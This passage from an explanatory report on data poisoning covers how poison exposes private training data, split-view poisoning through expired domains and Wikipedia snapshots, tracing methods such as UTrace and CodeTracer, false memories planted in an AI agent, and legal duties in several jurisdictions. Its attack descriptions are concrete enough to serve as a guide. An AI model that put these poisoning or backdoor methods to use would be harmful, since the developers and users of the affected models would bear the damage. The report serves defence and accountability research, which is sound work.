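More noise also helped the attacker. With ε = 0.75, 5–10% malicious clients were enough for highly effective attacks on LDPSGD and PrivateFL, even when the server filtered updates. Some of the damage comes from the noise itself, which makes the model worse even without an attack. These attacks were all indiscriminate, but Naseri and colleagues found in 2022 that local and central differential privacy can both reduce backdoors in federated learning. The effect of noise may therefore depend on the attacker's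 goal.

### Poison that exposes other people's data

Poisoning can also make a model reveal its other training data. In *Truth Serum*, Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues (2022) showed this with an attacker who wants to know whether a certain image was in a training set. The attacker adds several copies of the image with the same wrong label. The model learns to give the image that label, so the correctly labelled original, if present, becomes an outlier with a strong influence on the model.

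For one photograph of a ship, an unpoisoned model was at least 99.98% confident in the right label whether or not it had trained on the photograph. When 16 mislabelled copies were added to the training data, the model's confidence in the right label was between 0.4% and 28.5% if the original was also in the data, and at most 2.4% if it was not. Confidence above 2.4% therefore meant that the model had trained on the original.

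On CIFAR-10, adding eight poisoned copies of each target image raised the share of training images the attacker could identify from 7% to 59%, while the attacker wrongly flagged 0.1% of other images. The images that had been hardest to identify became much easier to identify. In a language model, 64 poisoned sentences cut the median number of guesses needed to find a six-digit secret from 9,018 to 230.

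Differential privacy limits what an attacker can learn about a victim's record, and the guarantee does not weaken as the number of poisoned records grows. Let D be the honest data, K the poison and z the victim's record. The datasets D ∪ K and D ∪ K ∪ {z} differ in one record however large K is, so adding z can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, plus δ. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, with ε = 2 and a negligible δ, the attacker could identify at most 0.1% × e², or 0.74%, of the training records. With ε = 8 the same bound exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. An attacker who wants to change the model's behaviour controls all k poisoned records, so the bound for that attacker is e^(kε).

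Tramèr and colleagues argue that private training would prevent their attack, but they tested a simpler defence that limits each example's loss. A moderate limit made poisoning much less useful to the attacker, though membership inference without poison still worked well. A very strict limit reduced membership inference without poison almost to chance and lowered the model's accuracy from 91% to 87%, but poisoning could still make the attack up to three times more successful.

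The researchers also considered two parties, such as hospitals, that train a model together using cryptography to hide their data from each other. One party can follow the protocol exactly and still poison the model through its choice of data, which the other party can't inspect because of the cryptography. When the malicious party supplied half the training data and gave every image the same label, it could identify half of the other party's images with a false alarm rate of 3%, down from 24% without poisoning.

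## Why protecting single models does not establish accountability

The defences described so far protect whoever applies them, but whether anyone is accountable for a poisoning depends on facts about people and organisations.

### What accountability requires

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, the political scientist Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a court, a regulator or a customer. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. According to *Designing Accountable Systems* (2021), this definition became popular in computer science because a systematic literature review used it.

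A forum also needs evidence to tell who did what and a standard to judge whether they should have acted differently. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the researcher Olsen, who says accountability includes establishing facts, assigning causality and applying norms to what people did.

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) distinguishes this mechanism from a looser use of "accountable" to mean a good quality close to "transparent" or "responsible". It warns that people who try to build that quality into a technology often treat accountability as a technical function. A model trained with differential privacy may deserve trust, but that training does not give a regulator an explanation of anyone's conduct.

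The table applies the five elements to a poisoned data source.

| Element | What a poisoning case needs | What a local defence supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | The person who planted the poison, and anyone whose conduct helped it spread | No one beyond the developer who used the defence |
| Standard | A rule or norm for each party, such as a duty to check whether listed content has changed | A technical setting, such as the share of data to delete or a value of ε |
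| Evidence | What each party did and knew, and which models trained on the poison | A filtered dataset, a hardened model or a bound |
| Forum | Someone entitled to question the parties and judge their answers | None |
| Consequences | A penalty, compensation or an order to change something | None |

The argument that local protection leaves accountability unmet has three premises:

1. A local defence produces a filtered dataset, a model that resists certain attacks, or a limit on how much a record can influence training.
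2. Holding someone accountable for poisoning a shared source requires facts about who did it, who else used the source, and what each of them knew and did.
3. The filtered dataset, the hardened model and the limit do not contain those facts.

A defence can therefore work perfectly and still leave nobody accountable. This does not imply that defences hinder accountability or that developers could do without them.

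The third premise holds for each defence, though for different reasons. An anomaly filter measures how unusual an example is but does not identify who wrote it. Adversarial training makes a model less sensitive to poison without identifying the poisoned examples. Differential privacy limits every record's influence on the model in the same way, whether or not there has been an attack.

Even finding a backdoor in a finished model does not show that someone planted it. Models can pick up such weaknesses from ordinary data, as with the photographer's watermark on the horse pictures, and Reese and colleagues report that this happens often.

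### One poisoned source and 20 developers

Suppose 20 developers train on the same poisoned source, and each has a filter that catches the poison 90% of the time. If the filters succeed or fail independently, the probability that all 20 catch it is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. On average, 18 developers have clean data and two train on the poison. The 18 have no need to tell the other two and may not know they exist.

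In practice, filters are often correlated because developers use the same open-source tools or train their filters on similar data. In the table, every developer still has a 90% chance of catching the poison, but those who share a filter either all catch it or all miss it.

| Filters in use | All 20 catch the poison | Nobody catches it | Average number who miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 independent filters | 12% | Practically never (10⁻²⁰) | 2 |
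| 4 independent filters, each shared by 5 developers | 66% | 0.01% | 2 |
| 1 filter shared by all 20 | 90% | 10% | 2 |

Correlation between filters makes it more likely that they all catch the poison, but also more likely that they all miss it. It also affects how much a warning could help. If the filters are independent, at least one almost always catches the poison, so requiring whoever finds it to warn the others would protect nearly everyone. If everyone uses the same filter, this requirement would achieve nothing, because they all either catch the poison or miss it.

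A developer also has to recognise poisoned data before it can warn others. Many filters delete a fixed share of the data, including clean examples, and nobody reviews the deleted examples. The developer then has to know whom to warn. The OECD's *Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security*, a guest post that gives its authors' own views, points out that a few poisoned public documents could reach many training runs. It calls for better channels for sharing information, because AI vulnerabilities often do not fit existing procedures for disclosing security flaws. Such channels would protect more developers, but a warning that a page is poisoned does not identify who poisoned it.

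### Poisoning datasets through expired web addresses

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studies real datasets that many developers share. Large image datasets often list only web addresses and captions, because republishing the pictures would be expensive and could raise privacy and copyright problems. Users download the pictures from the original sites, sometimes years after the maintainer compiled the list. If a site's owner stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy the name and serve different pictures from the same addresses. The paper calls this split-view poisoning, because the maintainer and the later user see different content.

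They checked ten datasets and found that an attacker could control at least 0.01% of each for no more than $60 a year. The $60 estimate for LAION-400M comes from this finding, and 0.01% of that dataset is about 41,000 pictures. COYO-700M had taken nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its pictures were already on expired domains that an attacker could have bought for less than $1,000.

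To test what such an attacker could achieve, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model on it. They left the captions alone because a domain's owner cannot change them. The attack succeeded 60% of the time in making the model misclassify a chosen picture as intended. In a separate test, poisoning made a safety filter wrongly flag a chosen picture as unsuitable more than 90% of the time.

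The researchers also bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged incoming requests without serving any pictures. They counted a visitor as downloading a dataset if it requested at least 90% of that dataset's addresses on their domains and at least half of its requests there were for those addresses. Over six months they recorded more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned.

They could count these downloads but not identify who made them, because they stored only a hash, or scrambled version, of each visitor's internet address. The maintainers could not identify the downloaders either, because users fetch the pictures directly from the listed sites. People who did not make the downloads were also exposed. Users rarely download the billion-picture datasets in full, but other curators draw on them for smaller collections. LAION-Aesthetics, for example, comes almost entirely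 from a larger LAION dataset, so its users can receive poisoned pictures from a list they have never used.

To find out whether someone had already carried out the attack, Carlini and colleagues then searched for domains that had changed hands since a dataset's release and now served different pictures. In CC3M, a collection of 3.3 million captioned pictures, the only such domain belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements. In LAION-400M, about 183 million pictures had changed within a year, but none of the few thousand domains that the researchers examined seemed malicious. Nobody had saved the original LAION files, so the researchers had to compare numerical summaries of the pictures. A changed picture is therefore weak evidence of an attack, and the evidence needed to confirm or rule out an attack may no longer exist.

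The researchers proposed a fix that all users of a dataset can share. The maintainer publishes a cryptographic hash of each picture, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all, and the user's download program discards any picture that does not match its hash. Six of the ten datasets adopted this, and the researchers added the check as an option to the most popular download tool. Publishing hashes is not enough by itself, since two older collections of faces already had them but most of the popular download scripts ignored the hashes.

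The hash check also discards a lot of data. Of the 3.3 million pictures originally in CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the other pictures still online had probably changed for harmless reasons, such as resizing. A hash that tolerates such changes would keep them, but an attacker could design poisoned pictures to match it. A failed check shows that a file has changed, but not who changed it or why.

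Carlini and colleagues also suggested a public log of the addresses, captions and hashes in each dataset. Users could then confirm that they had all received the same list, even if someone had broken into the maintainer's systems.

Wikipedia has a related problem, even though it records every edit. Many language models train on its periodic snapshots, which copy the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit an article shortly before it is copied. Volunteers may soon undo the edit on the live site, but the snapshot keeps it, and developers who train on the snapshot don't receive the correction. The researchers estimated, without making any edits, that an attacker could get malicious changes to 6.5% of English articles into a snapshot if Wikipedia did not limit or block the attacker's accounts. For other languages the figure ranged from about 1% to 25%. The researchers propose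 holding each snapshot back for a time and applying later corrections by trusted moderators before releasing it. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits that volunteers catch from 50% to 90%.

### The accountability horizon

Writers on accountability have long discussed the "many hands" problem, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that nobody can assign responsibility to any one of them. In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described how computer systems make this problem worse. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, extends her analysis to machine learning. *Computer Says No* (2021) quotes Wieringa's definition of algorithmic accountability as a "networked account" in which several actors have to explain and justify what they did.

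Actors cannot easily give a networked account if they don't know about each other. Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in a supply chain beyond which an organisation cannot see. An organisation generally knows its direct suppliers and customers, and perhaps whom they deal with in turn, but not what happens further along. Even this knowledge is incomplete, because customers usually cannot inspect how a supplier trained its model, and suppliers may not know what customers use it for.

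*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) suggests that companies keep knowledge of risks to themselves mostly for commercial confidentiality. But a company may also be unaware that it has created a risk, or the risk may arise only when several companies' products interact. *Position is Power* (2025) describes the same problem with system prompts. Each company in a chain can add its own instructions to a model but cannot see those the others have added.

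Problems spread easily under these conditions. Cobbe and colleagues give the example of a face recognition service that works badly for some groups of people. Every application built on the service inherits the fault, and its developers may notice only when something unexpected happens. Even then, they may struggle to find where in the chain the fault arose. A backdoor is harder still to notice, since nothing unexpected happens until someone uses the trigger.

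The horizon also affects which records survive. The information a forum needs depends on the forum and on what it wants to know. As Cobbe and colleagues point out, an organisation that does not know whom it may have to answer to may not know what to keep. For example, nobody saved the original LAION pictures, which would now help an investigator establish what had changed.

Cobbe and colleagues were writing mainly about AI services that companies buy from one another. The horizon can be even closer with a free public dataset, because there may be no contract or customer account connecting the maintainer with the people who use the data. The remedies they discuss include tracking how data flows between organisations and requiring suppliers to verify their customers' identities, as banks do. They note that some of these measures let an organisation see only a step or two further, and they do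 not think the problem is easy to solve.

### Mapping the supply chain

An outsider can sometimes see connections that the organisations in a chain cannot. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, November 2026) maps these connections. The researchers started with 36 developers of large models and searched for news articles, press releases and company blogs about them from November 2022 onwards. They used a language model to extract the relationships described in more than 13,000 documents. After they merged duplicates and removed organisations that rarely appeared, the map had 4,520 organisations and 37,472 ties. A tie reported in different months was counted once for each month.

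The ties seem mostly accurate. The researchers tried to check 50 against their sources and found 45 fully correct. They could not check four, and the remaining one described an established relationship as a proposed one.

If a poisoning began with a commercial supplier, an investigator could use such a map to find out whom to contact. For example, the map shows that the data-labelling company Scale AI has prepared or labelled training data for Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The investigator could then trace which companies use those developers' models. Cen and colleagues call mapping a necessary step towards better accountability, partly because it can show where regulators could intervene most effectively.

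But the map links organisations, whereas a poisoning investigation has to link a particular version of a dataset to a particular training run. The map can show that a labelling company has worked for a developer, but not that the developer trained a given model on a given batch. It also leaves out private deals, and about 80% of its ties rest on a single document. The searches used words such as "partnership", "deal" and "licensing", so they would tend to miss a developer who downloads a free list of web addresses without announcing it. Carlini and colleagues studied this case, which is among the hardest to find on the map.

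### Would better defences make blame unnecessary?

A strong objection is that if every developer had a good enough defence, poison would do no harm and there would be little reason to look for culprits. An attacker can be blamed only after the damage is done, and may be anonymous or in a country that will not cooperate, so prevention is often the only protection available.

However, the defence would have to be extremely reliable. If 800 users downloaded the same poison and each had an independent 99.9% chance of catching it, the probability that all of them would catch it is 0.999⁸⁰⁰, or about 45%. If they all relied on the same public filter, the attacker could test the poison against it privately and publish only what passed. An attacker who is never held accountable for failed attempts can also keep trying, for perhaps $60 per attempt.

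Defences have drawbacks even when every attack fails. Adversarial training and differential privacy often make models less accurate, and strict hash checks would have discarded more than half of CC3M. Without accountability, the defenders and their users bear these losses instead of the people whose conduct made the defences necessary.

### Filter logs and due care

A stronger objection to the third premise is that filtering can produce a log that serves as evidence, even though the filtered dataset may not identify anyone. If the developer recorded the web address, the time of the download, a hash of the content and the reason for deleting it, the log could show that a certain site served a certain file on a certain day. Several developers' logs together could show when the poison appeared and how far it spread. Such logs would contribute to accountability, and keeping them costs little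 compared with training a model.

A log is much less useful if it contains only anomaly scores. In the *Witches' Brew* test described earlier, about half the images the filter deleted were clean, so its log would have listed about as many innocent contributors as guilty ones. A developer whose filter missed the poison would have no entry for it, although that developer's users are the ones at risk. Even an accurate entry identifies only a web address, and the site's owner may be another victim whose server the attacker broke into. Such logs can start an investigation, but only if the developer keeps them and some forum can ask to see them.

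Adversarial training does not normally produce a list of suspect training examples. A developer who uses DP-SGD could record which examples had unusually large gradients, but publishing that list would reveal information about individual records, and the privacy guarantee does not cover that disclosure.

Another objection is that using a local defence shows due care. Developers, too, may owe an account to their customers or a regulator, and one who filtered the data and tested the model against adaptive attacks has a better answer than one who did nothing. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all its outside data and models fully, so it would be unreasonable to blame a developer for every poisoned example that gets through. They recommend combining several safeguards, including careful data sourcing and monitoring of the model in use.

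How much a defence proves about a developer's conduct depends on the standard applied. A developer could truthfully say it had used DP-SGD, which in the film-review tests worked well only against small numbers of poisoned records. To judge whether that was adequate, a forum would have to know what attack the developer had prepared for and why. It might also ask whether the developer warned anyone after finding poisoned data, which is a separate question from how well the developer protected its own model.

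There may also be no obvious forum for accountability. *Why Data Provenance will Define the Next Phase of AI Governance*, a policy blog post by Sackley, argues that the UK lacks one. One government department leads on AI safety, the National Cyber Security Centre leads on cybersecurity, and a research funder pays for data infrastructure, but none is responsible for the integrity of training data.

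A developer's defences are evidence only about its own share of responsibility. Even if the developer took due care, the person who bought the expired domain and the maintainer who published a list without hashes are each accountable for their own conduct. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* proposes dividing responsibility according to what each party contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented.

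### Tracing records after private training

Differential privacy can make an investigation harder, because it limits what a finished model reveals about any record, including a poisoned one. The bound on membership inference described earlier also applies when an investigator tests whether a model was trained on a suspicious web page. If the page is a single record, ε = 1 and δ is negligible, a test that wrongly implicates 1% of models that were not trained on the page can correctly identify at most 2.7% of those that were.

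The limit loosens as the number of records grows. For ten poisoned pages that always appear together, the guarantee no longer rules out a reliable test, though such a test might still be hard to find.

The guarantee also applies only to what the developer releases, so the developer can still keep a private list of the sources it used, with addresses, dates and hashes. Under local differential privacy, the collector can keep less because it never receives the true data, but it can still record which account sent each report. An investigator with access to the list could look up the suspicious page without testing the model. The list reveals whose data the developer used, so access to it has to be restricted, but the guarantee still holds against anyone who sees only the model.

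## Tracing poison to its source and assigning legal duties

A poisoning investigation involves four separate tasks: detecting that a model is poisoned, finding the training examples responsible, finding who supplied them, and holding that party responsible. Suppose a user reports that a coding assistant keeps inserting the same security flaw. The developer may trace the flaw to 20 files from one public repository, then learn that someone had broken into the owner's account. If the intruder lives in a country that will not cooperate, they may face no consequences even if they are identified.

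*Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2026), a survey, lists the evidence that an investigation needs: who acted, what they changed and when, and whether someone else can verify the answers. A developer that controls the whole training process may have most of this evidence in its logs. In federated learning it is harder to get, because the server never sees the raw data and may have tampered with the updates.

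### From a bad output to a suspect

Poisoning forensics starts from a known bad output. According to *TracLLM* (2025), which traces wrong answers to text in a model's prompt, a report of such an output can come from a user, a fact-checking system, a defence that flags attacks, or a developer testing the system. The investigator then scores the training data by how much it contributed to that output.

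One way to trace a bad output to its source is approximate unlearning, which adjusts the model to behave roughly as if it had never seen part of the training data. Investigators can then check whether the bad output disappears. Another way is to compare gradients. If training on an example pushes the parameters in the same direction as training on the bad output would, the example probably helped cause that output.

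Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *UTrace*, use gradients to score contributors. They designed the method for encrypted joint training, like that of the two hospitals described earlier. It works as follows:

1. At selected points in training, save the model's parameters, the learning rate η and a compressed gradient for every training example. Using only the last layers' gradients saves space.
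2. When someone reports a misclassified input, compute the gradient that training on this input with the wrong label would have produced at each saved point.
3. Score each training example z against the reported input ẑ by adding up how closely their gradients g align: s(z) = Σ_t η_t · cos(g_t(z), g_t(ẑ)).
4. Give each contributor the average of its k highest-scoring examples.
5. Rank the contributors and accuse those above a threshold. Rose and colleagues set the threshold using ordinary errors in clean models, so that it would wrongly accuse about 0.1% of the time.

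Averaging only a contributor's highest scores prevents clean data from diluting the scores of poisoned data. Suppose a contributor supplies 5,000 images, of which 50 are poisoned and score 1 while the rest average 0. The overall average is 0.01, but the average of the top 32 scores is 1. Averaging the top 32 scores worked well against several attacks.

Unlearning is less reliable for tracing poison when attackers spread it across several contributors. If two contributors hold copies of the same poisoned images, removing either one's data leaves the other's copies in place, so the bad output remains and neither contributor looks responsible. By contrast, an example's gradient score does not depend on how many copies there are.

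Rose and colleagues split CIFAR-10 among ten contributors and made one to four of them malicious. The table shows the share of malicious contributors that each method identified. Sleeper Agent is an image attack unrelated to the language-model study with a similar name.

| Attack | UTrace, one malicious | Unlearning, one malicious | UTrace, four malicious | Unlearning, four malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
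| Visible patch with wrong labels | 99.8% | 100% | 95.5% | 100% |
| The same, with noisy labels | 99.5% | 22.1% | 95.3% | 0% |
| Wrong labels on one kind of image | 72.2% | 92.1% | 24.0% | 1.6% |
| Sleeper Agent, a clean-label backdoor | 35.3% | 79.4% | 0.2% | 9.4% |
| *Witches' Brew*, clean-label and targeted | 50.0% | 25.0% | 0% | 0% |

In these tests, UTrace wrongly flagged at most 0.1% of honest contributors, compared with up to 2.5% for unlearning. UTrace is reliable enough to be useful against simple backdoors. But when four contributors shared clean-label poison, the kind careful attackers would choose, it flagged almost none of them.

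The ranking was more informative than the threshold. The top-ranked contributor was malicious in every trial against *Witches' Brew*, even with four attackers. This helps an investigator decide whom to examine first, but a ranking always puts someone at the top, including when the error has nothing to do with poison.

UTrace also assumes that fewer than half the contributors are malicious and that poisoned examples have gradients similar to the bad output's. Rose and colleagues suspect that an attacker could break the second assumption by changing the network's internal features less directly. Even a correct accusation identifies only who contributed the data, and that contributor may have unknowingly downloaded the poison from someone else.

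### Tracing poison in language models

Comparing gradients is now feasible for large fine-tuning datasets. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) processed 939,343 examples in about an hour on eight high-end chips, using gradients from only the last four blocks of the model. The paper tested the method on models that had started giving harmful answers on many subjects after fine-tuning on insecure code. A random insecure example scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time in a Mistral model, but only 60.4% of the time in a Qwen model, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Nobody had disguised the insecure code to evade tracing, so these results give little evidence of how well the method would work against an adaptive attacker.

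Most developers don't save gradients during training. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) presents CodeTracer, which needs only the fine-tuning data and a reported bad completion. A language model first describes the unsafe behaviour in the completion. A search then finds the 500 training files with code most similar to the unsafe part, and the language model judges whether each file has the same unsafe behaviour.

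In most tests, Gao, Quan and colleagues hid 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones. The tracing method CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files across eight attacks and three kinds of vulnerability, while ten other methods missed between 17% and 100%. Each CodeTracer trace cost about $0.33. CodeTracer also remained effective when attackers padded the malicious code or added comments meant to mislead the judge.

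The reported false positive rate is 0.00 partly because of rounding. In one test, CodeTracer flagged 40 of the 80,000 clean files along with nearly all of the 20 poisoned ones, so about two-thirds of the flagged files were clean. Some programmers probably wrote the same insecure code by mistake. Accusing the programmers who wrote those 40 files of sabotage would do harm, even though deleting the files would not.

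Searching for files that resemble the output can also fail completely. In *Winter Soldier*, a model learned to produce a secret sequence that was not in its training data. CodeTracer would find no similar files in such a case, although a gradient-based method might still work.

*DebugLM* (Mo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to link its responses to tags that identify the responsible dataset, and reports accurate tracing across several stages of training. A tag could identify whom to question if the dataset was bought from one supplier, but a web crawl has millions of authors, and a tag for the whole crawl would not show which of them wrote the poisoned text.

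Knowing who altered the data does not establish whether they did anything wrong. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that people use to protect their own pictures, including the unlearnable examples described earlier. A forensic tool might correctly trace a model's errors to an artist who had used one of these methods. Whether the artist or the developer should be held responsible for the errors depends on what each had the right to do, which can't be determined from gradients.

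### What a signed record proves

Tracing is easier if everyone who handles the data keeps verifiable records. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system for this, built at Intel Labs. A program on the computing provider's machines hashes every dataset, model and configuration file that enters or leaves a stage of the process. The work runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the hardware that can prove which software it ran and shields the work from the machine's operator.

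When a stage finishes, the program signs a record of the inputs, processing and outputs with a key created in the protected hardware. Each record includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, which links the records into a chain from the original dataset to the finished model. The records go into a public or restricted log that allows additions but makes later changes detectable. A customer or regulator can check the signatures, compare the hashes with the expected values and follow the chain back to the original dataset.

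This would fill a gap in the supply-chain map by Cen and colleagues, which links organisations but does not link dataset versions to training runs. If researchers found poison in one version of a dataset, anyone with access to the log could find the recorded models trained on that version. Atlas added less than 8% to training time in preliminary tests that fine-tuned two small language models. It still had limited support for the specialised chips that train large models.

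However, a valid signature shows only that the holder of a key vouched for certain data. Suppose an attacker publishes a poisoned page and a curator adds it to a dataset, then hashes and signs the dataset. Every later check will succeed because nobody has changed the page since. Atlas compares files with "golden values", which are hashes of known good versions, but someone has to decide that a version is good before registering it. The signature also identifies the curator or the machine, not the person who wrote the page.

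### A test with false memories

An August 2026 experiment shows that a correct record of a statement's origin can reveal little about whether the statement is true. *Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) tested the long-term memory of an AI agent rather than training data. The agent stores past conversations and searches them to answer questions. Each memory carried a label, rather than a signature, that correctly recorded whether it had arrived through a trusted channel, such as the user, or an untrusted one, such as a web page.

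Karunanidhi gave an agent 360 false memories, about 1.2% of its total. For example, one recorded that a user had 15 Spotify playlists when the user had 20. The agent's accuracy on 120 questions fell from 85% to 30%. A screening system that had caught 83.2% of hidden instructions in a different test rejected none of the false memories. A count of 15 doesn't look suspicious unless the system already has the correct count to compare it with.

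The agent ranked memories by a weighted sum that included their similarity to the question and the trustworthiness of their channel. With weights w_s for similarity and w_t for trust, an untrusted memory outranks a trusted one if its similarity is higher by more than

0.7 · w_t / w_s,

where 0.7 is the difference in trust between the two channels. At the default weights of 0.60 and 0.15, this margin was 0.175. The false memories copied the wording of the questions and were 0.32 more similar than the real evidence, so the labels made almost no difference. Changing the weights to 0.45 and 0.35 raised the margin to 0.544 and accuracy to 47.5%.

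The stronger weighting failed when correct information came through an untrusted channel. In a test without any false memories, Karunanidhi labelled the memories that contained the answers as untrusted. The agent then ranked them so low that it never retrieved any, and accuracy fell from 85.8% to 4.2%. Karunanidhi, whose company makes the memory system, suggests limiting the share of retrieved memories that can come from untrusted channels, but has not tested this. A developer who accepted only signed data from known suppliers would similarly lose most of the web, and would still accept any poison that a known supplier had signed.

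### Legal duties in the European Union

Laws relevant to data poisoning can require a local defence, a record or a report, or make someone liable. The table lists the main rules in four jurisdictions.

| Rule | Start date | Who it covers | What it requires or imposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | See below | Providers of high-risk systems | Local defence |
| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 11 | See below | Providers of high-risk systems | Data checks and a record |
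| EU AI Act, Article 73 | See below | Providers of high-risk systems | Report of serious incidents |
| EU AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 | August 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models | Record; for models with systemic risk, also security and reports |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Products sold after 9 December 2026 | Manufacturers, including software makers | Liability |
| California AB 2013 | January 2026 | Developers of generative AI | Public record |
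| California SB 53 | January 2026 | The largest AI developers | Report of critical incidents |
| US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act; UK Computer Misuse Act | 1986; 1990 | Attackers | Liability, mainly criminal |
| UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI | January 2025 | Developers who choose to follow it | Local defence and a record |
| China's interim measures on generative AI | August 2023 | Services offered to the public | Data quality and lawful sources |
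| China's cybersecurity incident measures | November 2025 | Network operators | Report |

The EU AI Act explicitly covers data poisoning in Article 15, which requires high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring or credit scoring, to have appropriate measures to prevent, detect and respond to it. The provider can meet this duty by protecting its own system. Article 10 requires the provider to manage its data properly, which includes considering where the data came from. Article 11 requires technical documentation that describes the data's provenance and how it was cleaned, and the Act gives outlier detection as an example of a cleaning method. This documentation could help an investigator, but it need not identify the author of every page.

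Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the national authority, normally within 15 days. The deadline is ten days after a death and two days after a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. An incident counts as serious only if it leads to certain harms, such as injury, serious property damage or a breach of fundamental rights. A provider that finds and removes poison before it causes such harm therefore does not have to report it under this article, even if other developers are still using the same data.

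Under the 2024 text, most of these high-risk duties were to start in August 2026, and those for AI in already regulated products, such as medical devices, in August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028, respectively, so the original dates may not hold.

The duties for general-purpose models, which include large language models, began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines in August 2026. For models that were already on the market when the duties began, providers have until August 2027 to comply. Providers must publish a summary of their training data. For scraped web data, the Commission's template has them list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken, with a lower requirement for small companies. A small site with 250 poisoned pages would probably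 not be on the list. Providers of models with systemic risk must also secure the model and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office.

The revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A person harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from the manufacturer without proving negligence, and a third party's contribution to the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. A patient injured by a medical device that poisoning made defective can therefore be compensated even if nobody identifies the attacker. The directive excludes free software developed outside a commercial activity, and its preamble states that information is not a product, so a volunteer who maintains a public dataset would probably not be liable.

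### Rules in the United States and the United Kingdom

The US has no general federal law on the integrity of training data. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners. SB 53 requires developers of the largest models to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. These incidents involve catastrophic risks or, in some cases, death or injury, so a developer who merely discovers a backdoor would usually not have to report it, as in the EU.

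Computer crime laws target the attacker. Someone who breaks into a server to alter a dataset clearly risks prosecution in the US and the UK. The risk is less clear for someone who puts poisoned text on their own website and waits for a crawler to copy it, because the laws in both countries depend on a lack of authorisation.

The UK has no single AI statute. Penningtons' *Legal perspectives on AI data poisoning*, a law firm's guide, explains that existing regulators apply five principles, including security and accountability, within their own sectors. Under the government's voluntary code of practice, which is more specific about tracing, developers who use public data should record at least the source, such as the page's address, and when they obtained it, so that they can check whether a reported poisoning attack affected them. When 20 developers use the same poisoned source, this helps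 more than most of the binding rules do, but only for developers who follow the code.

The guide advises customers to get the rest by contract. Its suggested terms include a warranty that the data is sound, a right to audit the supplier, deadlines for reporting incidents and a clear division of liability. Developers who train on anonymous web pages can't negotiate such terms because they have no known supplier to contract with.

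Penningtons also warns UK companies that the EU AI Act applies to them if customers in the EU use their systems' outputs. The maximum fine it quotes, €35 million or 7% of global turnover, is for prohibited uses of AI. The fine for breaching the high-risk duties described above is up to €15 million or 3% of global turnover.

### China and the April 2026 warning

*AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China*, an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents reported in the news, describes a covert industry that puts false data and backdoors into large models, and says foreign interference adds to the danger. An AI system wrote the entry's summary and the explanation of why the event was classified as an incident, meaning an event in which harm has occurred or is occurring. But the summary does not identify any affected model, attacker or victim. The monitor also carries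 a warning that its information should not be treated as the OECD's official view.

The news coverage from that month points to a warning rather than a specific attack. Global Times' *China’s state security authorities warn of AI-enabled data poisoning risks* (2026), published on 22 April, refers only to risks in its headline. The entry and the headline are good evidence that Chinese officials were worried about poisoning, but they don't establish that a particular attack took place, let alone that a foreign government was behind it.

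*数据攻防战里的矛与盾* (张 and 王, 2026), an article in *China Youth Daily*, describes generative engine optimisation, in which companies write web content so that chatbots will cite it. A drug company could use this to make a chatbot recommend its product to patients. This practice mostly influences what a chatbot finds when it searches the web. It counts as data poisoning in the sense used here only if developers later train on the false content.

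The legal researcher Gao Yandong told the newspaper that it is unclear how to divide liability between the advertiser, the optimisation firm and the model's developer. Existing law mostly distinguishes a platform from the people who post on it, and a chatbot answering a question does not fit either role well. Zhang Linghan, who directs an institute for AI law, said that ordinary promotion is legal but that the law can still apply to using technical means to make a model produce false information.

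China's interim measures require providers of public AI services to use data from lawful sources and to improve its accuracy. Under a 2024 technical standard, they should also keep records of the data they collect and reject any source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful. That threshold would not stop a backdoor that needs only 250 documents. Ethical guidelines issued in May 2026 call for a way to trace responsibility when a model's false statements cause harm, but Zhang Linghan describes them as a soft constraint.

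Enforcement has increased too. According to MLex's *China broadens AI cleanup campaign to target new security risks* (2026), China's internet regulator added data poisoning to a four-month campaign against abuses of AI. The campaign may reach optimisation firms in China, but attackers abroad are much harder to reach.

### Poisoning by states

If a government poisons another country's data, international law may apply, but much of it was written for more visible attacks. Samuel White, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, examines the problem in Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026). During an armed conflict, the ordinary laws of war cover poisoning. An operation reasonably expected to cause injury or damage may count as an attack, even if the harm comes later and through software.

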